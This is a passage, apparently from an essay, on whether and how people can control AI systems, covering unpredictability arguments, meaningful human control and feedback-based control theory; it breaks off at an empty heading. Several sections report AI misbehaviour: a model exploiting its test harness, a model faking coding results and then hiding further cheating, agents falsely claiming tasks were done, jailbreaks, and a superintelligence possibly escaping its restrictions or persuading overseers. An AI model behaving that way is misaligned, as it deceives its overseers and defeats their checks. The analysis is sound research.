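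Yampolskiy accepts all of this. He mentions Deep Blue, grants that people can still predict better than chance, and concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe. His proof shows only that nobody can predict everything a superintelligence does, which is a weaker version of step 3 than the argument requires. The conclusion that nobody controls a superintelligence follows only if control requires predicting everything it does.

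The chess example has limits too. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because the rules of chess define winning and they wrote the program to pursue it. Nobody wrote down the aims of a language model, which come out of training along with everything else. And a chess program can only make chess moves, so if you know that it will win, you know nearly everything that matters. Outside chess it can matter a great deal how a system gets what it is after. (It would also have been little comfort to Kasparov to be able to predict that Deep Blue would win. He could foresee the result and had no control over it.)

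### The case from incidents

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could break into computers. The model had to find a secret file on a server, but because of a bug the server never started. The model found a second flaw that let it into the program hosting the whole test, and wrote start-up instructions that copied the file straight to it. Anyone could have predicted that o1 would go after the file, but its testers did not predict that its route would run through their own software.

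The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that because developers grow their models rather than design them, they can't find the root cause when one misbehaves and can only try fixes and patch the particular problem. When xAI's Grok chatbot misbehaved, for instance, the company changed its instructions and complained that the trouble lay deeper. In 2025 a programmer reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked the results of coding tasks, apologised when he caught it, and then cheated again in places where it was harder to spot. Within hours of a new model's release, people often find a prompt that gets around its training.

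These incidents show that patches sometimes fail, but not how often, since MIRI chose them to support its argument and several come from artificial tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of worrying behaviour in models up to mid-2025 and found the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a judgement of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of the risk.

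Even if MIRI's description of how developers work is accurate, it doesn't show that they lack control. People trained horses by trial and error for thousands of years without understanding how their brains worked, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Trial and error can give people control of something if they can see their errors and survive them. The report about Sonnet is worrying because it suggests that a correction can make errors harder to see. MIRI's larger fear is that people might not survive the first serious error with a superintelligence.

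### Four ways to stop a car

If control comes in degrees, proving that nobody can have complete control does little to show how much control people can have. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) answers this objection by distinguishing four kinds of control, based on what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
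- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order at all. It stops at the gym, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives people both complete control and complete safety. An explicitly controlled car will carry out a dangerous order. It also can't obey every order, because it can neither obey nor disobey the order "Disobey!" without contradiction. With delegated control, the passenger may be perfectly safe, but the car is in charge. He says the two kinds in between trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither.

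The paradox of the order "Disobey!" is sound, but it proves very little about control. No listener can comply with every sentence in English, so if control required that, nobody would ever have controlled anything. A sergeant who gives a recruit this order, for example, still commands his platoon.

The trade-off between safety and control depends on treating literal obedience as the purest form of control. On the usual definition, people control a system if they can get it to do what they intend, and hardly anyone who asks a car to stop intends it to stop where it is likely to be hit. The car that pulls onto the shoulder is therefore both safer and under better control than the one that stops in the fast lane, and the passenger gives up nothing he wanted by moving from explicit to implicit control. He starts to give up something later, somewhere between the car taking him to a rest stop and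 taking him to the gym, when it begins to act on its own view of what is good for him.

Yampolskiy also writes that partial control is probably insufficient "in most cases". His paper doesn't establish this, because it deliberately examines only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself to become more intelligent, and leaves average and easy cases for later work. He reasons that anyone who could control the hardest system could also control simpler ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that simpler systems are uncontrollable if the hardest one is. Yampolskiy himself says that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, because people can check its code. He also describes a possible equilibrium in which people give up some of an AI's capability for more control over it, and he thinks such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

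### One decision may be enough

Yampolskiy replies that partial control is not good enough if a single uncontrolled act can be fatal. In *Unownability of AI* he imagines asking an AI for a Covid vaccine. The vaccine does well in trials and doctors give it to almost everyone. But the AI, reasoning that fewer people would mean fewer new variants of the virus, has added something that will make the grandchildren of everyone vaccinated infertile. The AI's makers correctly predicted that the vaccine would work, just as Deep Blue's makers predicted that it would try to win, but they failed to predict the infertility, which mattered far more.

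The vaccine example shows why Yampolskiy wants understanding as well as prediction. Predictions based on past behaviour fail when a system does something harmful for the first time, and no trial will detect a harm that takes two generations to appear. The example is biologically far-fetched, however, and biologists could examine the vaccine without understanding the AI that designed it, since checking a product is often easier than understanding its producer.

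He has made the same case in a podcast interview, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into its premises. He argues that people can recover from an ordinary security failure and do better next time, but cannot recover from extinction. Keeping a superintelligence safe permanently would therefore mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. He compares this to building a perpetual motion machine.

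Suppose a system takes a billion actions, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that it gets through all of them safely is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000, or about 37%. A developer whose predictions were right 99.9999999% of the time would have extremely good behavioural control by any normal standard, but would still have about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe. An online essay, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, adds that the more a system can do, the more precisely people have to predict its goals or actions for it to be safe enough.

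The calculation assumes that each of the billion actions *could* be catastrophic, which is true of very few systems in use today. A bank's agent, for example, cannot waive more in fees than a software cap allows, whatever it writes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues similarly that a superintelligence could break out of its restrictions quickly only if it found a flaw in them, had the information and access needed to exploit it, and acted before anyone responded. Whether it could do these things depends on how people have built the system, and high intelligence alone does not guarantee that it could. Uuk and colleagues likewise allow that people might control a system with the wrong goals if the safety measures around it were good enough.

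The dispute is therefore about step 2, specifically whether control requires predicting *every* decision. It does if any decision might be catastrophic and irreversible. If people can notice an unforeseen decision in time and limit its damage, they need to predict much less. Yampolskiy's premise is clearly false for an agent that waives fees. An agent that advises on mortgages can do more harm, but only to one household at a time, so the bank can limit that harm if it knows roughly which mistakes the agent makes and checks enough of the advice to catch them.

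The premise is most plausible for a superintelligence, because the restrictions on it might not hold. A system much smarter than the people overseeing it could find flaws in the restrictions that they had missed, or persuade one of them to lift the restrictions. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the obvious way to find out would be to build such a system.

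## The view that control means answering to human reasons

People may be able to control a machine without predicting its every move, provided its behaviour responds to their reasons and somebody understands the machine they have put into use. Philosophers call this *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep meaningful control over such weapons, but nobody had explained in detail what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

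Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. In this theory, the process that leads to a person's action must be able to respond to reasons, and it must be her own. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in trouble in the street may know that she ought to help and still be unable to leave the house, so the process fails to respond to a reason she accepts. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn these two requirements into conditions they call tracking and tracing.

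### Tracking and tracing

*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Whether a system does this depends on how it would behave if the reasons or facts were different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer beat Nadal on television and conclude that he is this year's Wimbledon champion. In fact, rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's final too. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost, so you didn't know it.

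A machine can make the right decision by luck. Suppose a bank wants its customer-service agent to be lenient with people in mourning. The agent tracks this reason if it waives a fee for a man who writes that his wife has died, does not waive it for a man who only complains about the bank's bereavement form, and would stop waiving such fees if the bank dropped the policy. An agent that waives the fee for anyone who types "bereavement" does not track the reason, even if everyone who typed the word this week was in mourning.

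*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition. Philosophers use the same idea to explain why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash. He could not drive properly when he crashed, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

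A person at the controls may meet neither condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of a weapon operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". If the light came on for a school bus, she would still press the button, so her moral reasons make no difference to what the weapon hits. She may also not know what makes the light come on.

Conversely, a system that nobody is watching may satisfy both. The military scholar Roorda argues that commanders remain in control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching it, because they will then use it only where it behaves as they intend. Critics reply that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone to be present, but they doubt that the procedures are enough. A general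 would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could obey the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could deactivate it in time.

People can also make tracking easier by changing a machine's surroundings. A car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under control in a lane that cyclists can't enter. The bank's cap on fee waivers works in a similar way when no employee is reading the chats.

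### A car that brakes correctly

Suppose an automated car brakes when a child runs into the road. It would brake for any child, but not for a plastic bag, on the roads and in the weather its makers designed it for. It therefore tracks the driver's reasons, and everyone else's, for not hitting children. But the driver believes the car can handle any conditions. He does not know that low sun can blind its cameras, or that he would then have to take over at once.

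This doesn't yet show that tracing fails, because the condition requires only one suitable person, who could be an engineer at the carmaker. Tracing fails if the engineers who know about the low sun regard any accident as the driver's problem because he accepted the terms and conditions. The driver may agree that he is responsible, but he doesn't understand the car.

The failure matters even though nobody has been hurt, because nobody is ready to act when tracking breaks down. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot mistook a white truck for part of the sky and crashed into it, killing the driver, who was supposed to be supervising. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent such an accident, as well as to find someone to blame. More human involvement does not always mean more human control. Better training for drivers would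 help, but so would better automation, such as a car that slows down and stops when its driver ignores its warnings.

### Four properties for designers

Engineers need something more specific to build than "responsiveness to moral reasons". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore derives four properties that designers can work on. It illustrates them with automated cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews on words, facial expressions and tone of voice.

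- The system has explicit moral boundaries and stays inside them. Carmakers already specify the conditions in which an automated car *can* drive, and designers should also specify where and how a system *ought* to operate. (A hammer can injure a person, but that is not an acceptable use of it.)
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the situation. A driver and a car must not each assume that the other is steering, and an employer, an applicant and the software should mean the same thing by "teamwork".
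- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that warns its driver at the last second leaves him with authority he can't use.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to people who know that they are responsible. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should realise this at the time, and afterwards it should be easy to find the decisions that led to a given outcome.

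The hiring software does badly on this list. The employer sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire, but gets no explanation of the scores and so can hardly tell whether they measure anything relevant. A bank would have a similar problem if it put one employee in charge of ten thousand chats a day, because she would have the responsibility, and perhaps the authority, but would not be able to oversee them all.

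Moral boundaries are the hardest of the four to build. Engineers can use satellite positioning to keep a drone out of an area, but they have no comparable way to keep a system from acting unfairly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that these boundaries will remain blurred and that people will have to judge when a system should depart from them. They hold that a system which completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but they don't claim that having all four is enough.

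### Responsibility without foresight

Matthias saw a responsibility gap in the learning elevator case because nobody could have predicted the delay. If control means tracking and tracing, it doesn't require that prediction. The manufacturer needs to know that such an elevator will sometimes leave people waiting, accept that this is her responsibility, and make the elevator respond to passengers' reasons, for instance by giving priority to anyone who has waited five minutes. A responsibility gap can still arise if nobody meets these conditions, but people can prevent it through design and training.

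*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. In its main example, the head of a research group has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If she had to approve each one, the agent would be of little use. Instead, she writes down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. Later she reads the records and revises her instructions. Some faults appear only when she looks at the records as a whole. Each refusal of a meeting might have been reasonable, but over a week the agent may have turned away mostly students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice.

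Now suppose her instructions were good and the agent still exposed a colleague's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues argue that she owes the colleague an explanation, even if she doesn't deserve blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against exposing it. They reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against leaks in general.

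This argument is convincing about who owes an explanation. But Baum and colleagues say she owes it whether or not she controlled the particular message, so being answerable for a system, like being liable for it, doesn't prove that she controls it. They also admit that written instructions and regular reviews can create an appearance of control without changing what the agent does.

Tracking and tracing both come in degrees. No system responds to every relevant reason every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a threshold of reliability that varies with the task. A robot that cares for patients, for example, should respond more reliably to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. People's understanding of a system also varies, and a manager who has read thousands of the agent's chats understands it better than one who has read only the supplier's brochure. Cavalcante Siebert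 and colleagues say that improving any of their four properties gives people more meaningful control, and that how much is enough depends on the context. They are probably right, but a bank deciding whether its agent is good enough will need a more definite standard.

### Whose reasons?

Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but the definition doesn't specify which humans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the uncomfortable consequence that a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is under meaningful human control if a commander knowingly uses it to gain the advantage of an unlawful attack. The weapon is responding to her reasons, even though they are bad.

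The bank's shareholders may want the agent to waive as few fees as possible, while each customer wants his own fee waived and the public wants the bank to treat similar customers alike. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest arranging reasons by their distance from the action. A driver's wish to accelerate now is close to it, her plan to get home safely is further away, and the traffic laws are further still. A designer could prioritize the more distant reasons, so that a car would pull over at the scene of an accident even if its driver would rather go home. But another designer could put the driver first, and the scale doesn't determine which designer is right.

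Herman Veluwenkamp, another philosopher, raises the deeper problem that tracking reasons may not show who is responsible for a system. He argues that a system should track the reasons that really count in favour of an action, which may differ from the ones that motivate someone. Some of these reasons may apply to everybody. If the bank's agent avoids misleading customers because misleading people harms them, it is tracking a reason that everyone has, so tracking doesn't single out anyone as responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that people's roles make such reasons their own. The head of the research group, for example, has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to mentor as a supervisor. This answer works for one person with one AI secretary, but they leave aside cases in which several people share the oversight of a system, where disagreement matters most.

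A simpler reply is that control is always control by somebody. If the agent follows the bank's policy against the customers' wishes, the bank controls it. Whether the bank *should* have the last word is a question for law and politics, and a definition of control doesn't have to settle it. But campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" to reassure the public about weapons, and people wouldn't be very reassured to hear that a weapon responds faithfully to somebody's reasons.

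### Checking an opaque model

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons, which is hard to establish when nobody can interpret its weights. Good results are not enough to establish it. The wolf detector that had learned to recognise snow gave excellent results as long as every picture of a wolf had snow in it and the other pictures did not.

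Showing the model a husky in the snow could have exposed the fault without anyone opening up the model. The bank can test its agent in the same way, changing one thing at a time. It can send a customer's message with and without the death in the family, describe the death in different words, or change only the customer's name. But these tests cover only the differences that somebody thought of. The agent's own reports are not a safe substitute. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. They argue that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until people can check its conduct against its instructions.

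Control through reasons therefore depends partly on prediction. An agent could track the bank's reasons without anyone being able to predict what it will do, but the bank's staff can know that it tracks them only if they can say roughly how it would respond if a customer's circumstances were different. They need to predict its responses to kinds of cases, which is far less than Yampolskiy demands and fairly close to what negligence law requires.

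### Controlling something like a person

The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions the assumption, held by most people who worry about control of AI, that more control is better. People admire self-control, he points out, but think it wrong for one person to control another completely. Control over an AI system may be good in itself if the system is an extension of its user's own agency, much as self-control is. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks that a robot that looks and behaves like a human being can *represent* a person, and that complete control over it then represents something deeply wrong. Because it may also be dangerous not to control such a robot, he recommends that people avoid building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as their use in therapy for autistic children.

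One critic has replied that hardly anybody wants complete control over robots or people. Even a jealous partner doesn't want to decide how often the other one blinks. People want considerable control, and having it over others is often unobjectionable. The head of a research project may insist that her team meet its deadlines, and a teacher may stop pupils from smoking in the classroom, although neither may dictate anyone's religion. Nyholm would then have to explain why the owner of a humanlike robot resembles the jealous partner more than the head of the project.

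Control through reasons resembles good management, since a user does not have to dictate every step to a system that responds to her reasons. But the researchers on the project agreed to work there and can resign. A humanlike robot that can neither agree to its work nor resign still looks more like a slave than an employee, so the reply weakens Nyholm's objection but does not fully answer it.

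## The view that control is a feedback process and comes in degrees

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without predicting the weather or understanding why the room is cold. It measures the temperature, switches the heating on if the reading is too low, and measures again. Engineers call this feedback, and they rely on it to run aircraft and chemical plants that they can describe only roughly. If control of an AI system works the same way, a bank can control its customer-service agent without foreseeing each reply, as long as it notices when the agent goes wrong and can correct it in time. The bank may do this well or badly, so on this view control comes in degrees.

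### What the loop needs

Chin and colleagues give the broadest recent account of this kind, defining control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anyone does. An honest lottery winner gets what she wanted but doesn't control the draw, because she couldn't win reliably. As with the sunrise, an instruction to be polite gives the bank no control over an agent that would have been just as polite without it.

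They argue that control requires four things:

- *Setting goals.* The bank has to be able to choose goals, and to change them when they turn out to be unattainable or pointless.
- *A working control loop.* The bank has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Then it has to sense again, partly to find out what its last intervention did.
- *Requisite variety.* The bank needs enough possible responses for the disturbances it meets. The idea comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A heater that can't cope with a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
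- *Goal alignment.* The parts of the system, including any AI agents, must pursue goals that fit well enough with the bank's own. Air Canada's chatbot, Chin and colleagues suggest, was presumably aiming to seem helpful, and this conflicted with the airline's policy on discounts.

A system's intrinsic variety is the range of responses available to it. Control depends on its effective variety, the range it will actually use. The bank's engineers might be able to rewrite the agent's instructions in five minutes, but if a committee that meets once a month has to approve every change, the bank can respond only once a month. Variety and alignment can also conflict. If the bank restricts its agent to a hundred approved answers, the agent will rarely contradict bank policy, but it won't be able to help a customer whose problem isn't on the list.

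Interpretation, prediction and correction each have a place in the loop. The bank can sense what the agent is doing by interpreting its activations or by reading its chats. Prediction is mainly used in deciding, because the bank needs some idea of what a remedy will do before choosing it. Interpretation helps here too, since someone who knows the cause of a fault is more likely to pick the right repair. Correction is the intervention step, when the bank applies the remedy.

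Chin and colleagues draw on Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates. The model can be very crude. A thermostat's model is just that heating warms a room. But a model that leaves out an important effect can cause trouble. For example, when researchers retrained chatbots to respond more warmly, the chatbots made more errors.

Feedback also works badly when effects arrive late. In a hotel shower with a long pipe, a guest turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further and scalds himself. He needs to predict the effect of the first turn because he makes the second before he can feel it.

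### Who controls what, and at which level

Chin and colleagues use the examples of a shepherd and a delivery company to argue that the question "who is in control?" has no answer until someone specifies the goal. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock across a valley but has little control over where each sheep steps. A delivery company controls when parcels arrive but not how its drivers change gear. If one driver gets lost, the company loses control of that van for an afternoon but may still deliver everything on time.

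On this account, nobody has absolute control of anything. No goal is certain, every feedback loop can fail, no system has a response to every disturbance, and anyone who delegates a task gives up some control over it. Some social theorists conclude that people cannot control complex social systems at all and can only disturb them. They recommend watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they themselves mean by control.

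Their definition is about controlling outcomes, and controlling the AI is only a means to that. The bank could lose all control of its agent, disconnect it, hire forty clerks and still control its customer service. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If a court receives more AI-generated fake evidence than its staff can check, it loses some control over its verdicts.

Under the general form of this definition, anyone who sets only goals they can reliably achieve is in control. This is awkward, because an organisation could then gain control by aiming for less. A bank that gave up on accurate mortgage advice and aimed only for prompt replies would qualify. Chin and colleagues also define control of a particular goal, and by that test the same bank has no control over accuracy. This narrower definition is more useful for judging AI systems, but they still let whoever sets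 the goal decide what counts as reliable, which a practical grading scale would have to settle.

### An agent that the bank can only half steer

For simple systems, engineers can say exactly what partial control amounts to. Suppose the bank tracks two numbers about its agent, with zero as the ideal for both. The first is how far the agent's tone has moved from normal. The second is how far its advice has drifted from bank policy. Changes in tone half wear off each week. The drift feeds on itself, because the agent consults its own old chats, and it grows by 10% a week. The bank has one lever, a weekly adjustment to the agent's instructions. (All the numbers are invented.) Engineers write such a system as

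x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The *state* x(t) is the pair of numbers, tone and drift, in week t. The *input* u(t) is that week's adjustment. A is a table of numbers describing how the state changes if the bank does nothing. In this example it has 0.5 and 1.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so tone and drift don't affect each other. B gives the effect of one unit of input on tone and on drift.

Suppose the instructions affect only tone, so that B = (1, 0). Then the equation splits into two:

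- tone next week = 0.5 × tone this week + the adjustment
- drift next week = 1.1 × drift this week

The adjustment doesn't appear in the second line, so the bank can't affect the drift by changing the instructions. This is harder to spot in larger systems, so engineers use a test that Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. They write down B, the state that a one-unit adjustment produces from rest, and AB, the state a week later. If B and AB point in different directions, the bank can combine adjustments to reach any state. The number of independent directions is the *rank* of the table [B, AB], and a system with two numbers in its state needs a rank of 2 to be fully controllable. Here B = (1, 0) and AB = (0.5, 0) point the same way, so the rank is 1 and the system is not fully controllable.

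Whether this matters depends on whether the drift grows or shrinks by itself. If it starts at a barely noticeable 0.01 and grows by 10% a week, it reaches 0.01 × 1.1^50, or about 1.17, after 50 weeks. If it instead shrank by 10% a week, it would fall to about 0.00005 over the same period and the bank could ignore it. Yampolskiy's claim that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases fits the first system but not the second, although the bank has the same means of control in both.

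Now suppose the instructions have a slight effect on the advice after all, so that B = (1, 0.01). Then AB = (0.5, 0.011), which points in a slightly different direction from B, so the system passes the yes-or-no test for controllability. In theory, the bank can now set the tone and advice however it wants. Say both start at zero and the bank has two weeks to make a change. To change the tone by one unit and leave the advice where it was, it needs adjustments of about −1.7 and then 1.8. To change the advice by one unit and leave the tone where it was, it needs about 167 and then −83. Halfway through that second change, the agent's tone would be 167 units from normal, which would presumably drive away the bank's customers, so the bank could not use this control in practice.

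A smaller adjustment is enough if the bank has more time, because a one-unit adjustment to the instructions, left to grow, would shift the advice by one unit in about 50 weeks. Waiting can also let the drift grow too large to correct. Suppose the bank can't adjust the instructions by more than one unit a week without confusing the agent. Its strongest correction then takes 0.01 off the drift each week, while the drift grows by a tenth of its size. The two balance when the drift is 0.1, so the bank can bring the advice back into line only while the drift is below that level. Left uncorrected, a drift of 0.01 passes 0.1 in week 25. With the same limit on adjustments, the bank therefore keeps control of the advice if it checks the agent every month but loses it if it checks every six months.

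### What the bank can see

All this assumes that the bank knows the drift. It may have to work the drift out from one reading a week, y(t) = C x(t), where C sets how much each number contributes to the reading. Engineers call a system *observable* if a series of readings is enough to recover the state. The test is like the one for steering, in that when the state has two numbers, C and CA must point in different directions.

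If the bank measures only tone, C = (1, 0) and CA = (0.5, 0), and the test fails. The readings would be the same whether the drift was 0.01 or 100. If the bank instead uses a complaints score that adds tone and drift, C = (1, 1) and CA = (0.5, 1.1), and the test passes. If the tone is 1 and the drift 0.01, and the bank changes nothing for a week, the score goes from 1.01 to 0.511. If the first score had come entirely from tone, the second would have been 0.505. The bank can work out the drift from the extra 0.006. But an error of 0.006 in the second score could make the drift look twice as large or look like zero, so observability also comes in degrees.

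A system can pass one test and fail the other. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could stop his machines whenever he liked but didn't see that he needed to. Someone with good monitoring but no permissions can see when a system needs to be stopped but can't stop it.

### Language models as systems to steer

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, apply this approach to generative models, which include chatbots, image generators and some robot controllers. They argue that people can govern a system's behaviour without fully understanding it. Engineers never fully described a jet engine with equations, but they could measure a few quantities that mattered and correct them as the engine ran. They analyse a model as four processes, each along its own "axis":

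- On the *token* axis, the model combines information from the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text so far.
- On the *depth* axis, the resulting activations pass through the model's layers one after another.
- On the *generation* axis, the reply grows a token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.
- On the *interaction* axis, the customer answers the reply, and the model starts on another.

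The processes are nested. In one exchange with a customer, the model generates many tokens, and each token takes a pass through every layer. Training is a slower loop around all of them. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training on human feedback as a control loop in which people's preferences are the signal and the training algorithm is the controller.

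Amo Alonso and Pavone's clearest example is on the depth axis. Researchers first fit a sensor, a weighted sum of activations that estimates some feature of the text, such as how negative it is, and choose a permitted range for its reading. At each layer, a controller then makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the reading into range. If the upper limit is 0.5, the controller lowers a reading of 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves a reading of 0.4 unchanged. With this method, the language model Llama-3-8B wrote less negative text that sounded as natural as before, and a simulated robot moved more slowly without failing more of its tasks.

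A bank that runs a downloaded model could install such a controller, but one that rents its model usually can't, because the bank can act only on the interaction axis. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this the hardest axis to govern. They think a controller there should be the last line of defence, because the inner processes have already finished by the time it acts.

They describe their framework as "far from being a finished theory". Researchers have designed and tested each controller on a single axis, although a change on one axis affects the others, and nobody has yet combined the controllers into one. The controllers are also additions to models built without them. Most controllers use very simple methods because control theory's more powerful tools were not made for systems with billions of parameters.

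*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) divides AI control into ten layers, from computer hardware up to public policy. A flaw in one layer can weaken the layer above, as when a badly designed supply of training data undermines a good safety filter. The middle layers, which cover training, behaviour and the model's internal workings, are especially difficult to control because their states are enormous and only partly observable. Perrier nevertheless thinks control theory can help people estimate how much control they have at each layer and how uncertain that estimate is.

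### Finding out what a model can be made to do

Nobody can write down A and B for a language model, but people can find out by experiment which outputs they can get from it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) does this by sampling. It calls an output *reachable* from a given opening if some permitted series of messages produces it. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if all of them are reachable from every opening, and partially controllable over those reachable from most openings.

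The experimenter divides the possible outputs into N groups. If a group turns up with probability p or more on each attempt, the chance of missing it m times in a row is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one such group is at most N(1 − p)^m, so the experimenter picks an m that makes this small enough. With ten groups and p = 0.05, 104 attempts are enough to be 95% sure of having seen every group whose probability is at least 0.05.

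In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a given degree of formality, from 0 to 1. Another program scored each story. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic reply stating the score requested, the score produced, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it from at least 90% of openings, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The models often overshot the target, even though the replies showed how far off they were.

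A model that can produce the full range of outputs may also fail to produce the one requested. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but with no examples, a version with 14 billion parameters still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and control improved with size, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. The gap between what a model can produce and what it produces on request is still worth testing in a model of any size.

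Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the inputs, openings and scoring method that the experimenter chose. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore go too far when they suggest that regulators could use such tests as certificates because the guarantee doesn't depend on any particular distribution of prompts. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could produce the requested levels of formality, so a model that fails with the standard messages may succeed with different ones. The tests can also miss rare outputs. With outputs sorted into ten groups, an experimenter would need about 5.3 million attempts to be 95% sure of having seen every group that turns up once in a million attempts. That calculation assumes messages are picked at random, which an attacker wouldn't do.

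The internal states a person can put a model into also depend on that person's access to it. People who hold a model's weights can alter its activations directly (activation steering). Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that this almost always puts the model into an internal state that no prompt can produce. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a vast space, and the chance that steering moves the model from one of these points exactly onto another is zero. The researchers also searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered states of three widely used models and found none.

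Mishra and colleagues warn that when researchers break a model's safety training by steering its internal states, they haven't shown that a customer could break it with a prompt. This is right, but the proof doesn't rule out that possibility. It concerns exact internal states, and many slightly different states can lead to the same words, so a prompt might produce the same harmful reply through a different state.

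### How consistent the agent is

An agent that behaves consistently is easier to steer. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) proposes measuring three properties of an agent that people tend to conflate: capability, generality and control. It derives capability and generality from a curve showing how often the agent succeeds at tasks of each difficulty.

*Capability* is the area under the curve. Unlike an average score, it doesn't fall when someone adds impossible tasks. *Generality* is how steeply the curve falls. Suppose one agent answers every question up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, while another answers half the questions at every difficulty up to 10. Both have an area of 5, so they are equally capable, but the first is more general in this sense. A bank would usually prefer the first agent, because it could give that agent all the easy questions and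 keep the hard ones for its staff.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo use *control* to mean the agent's own control, or how reliable and deliberate its actions are. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and must avoid pits. Its control on a given grid is Hmax − H. H is the entropy of the squares it visits, which measures how widely its visits are spread, and Hmax is the largest value H could take. On a grid of 16 squares, an agent equally likely to be on any of them has an entropy of 4 bits and therefore no control. One that divides its time equally among four squares has an entropy of 2 bits and a control of 2. The agent's overall control is an average over the grids on which it usually succeeds.

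They claim that more control means less risk, because an agent that strays less has fewer chances to fall into a pit. This is plausible as a tendency, but it has exceptions. An agent that keeps to a single path but steps into a pit once in fifty trips has more control, and also more risk, than one that wanders all over the safe squares and always arrives.

An agent's control over itself also cannot replace the bank's control over the agent. If the agent refused every fee waiver regardless of its instructions, its behaviour would be consistent and the bank could predict it, but the bank could not correct it. Burden and Hernández-Orallo accept that deliberate behaviour is reassuring only if the agent's goals are safe.

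### Where the analogy breaks down

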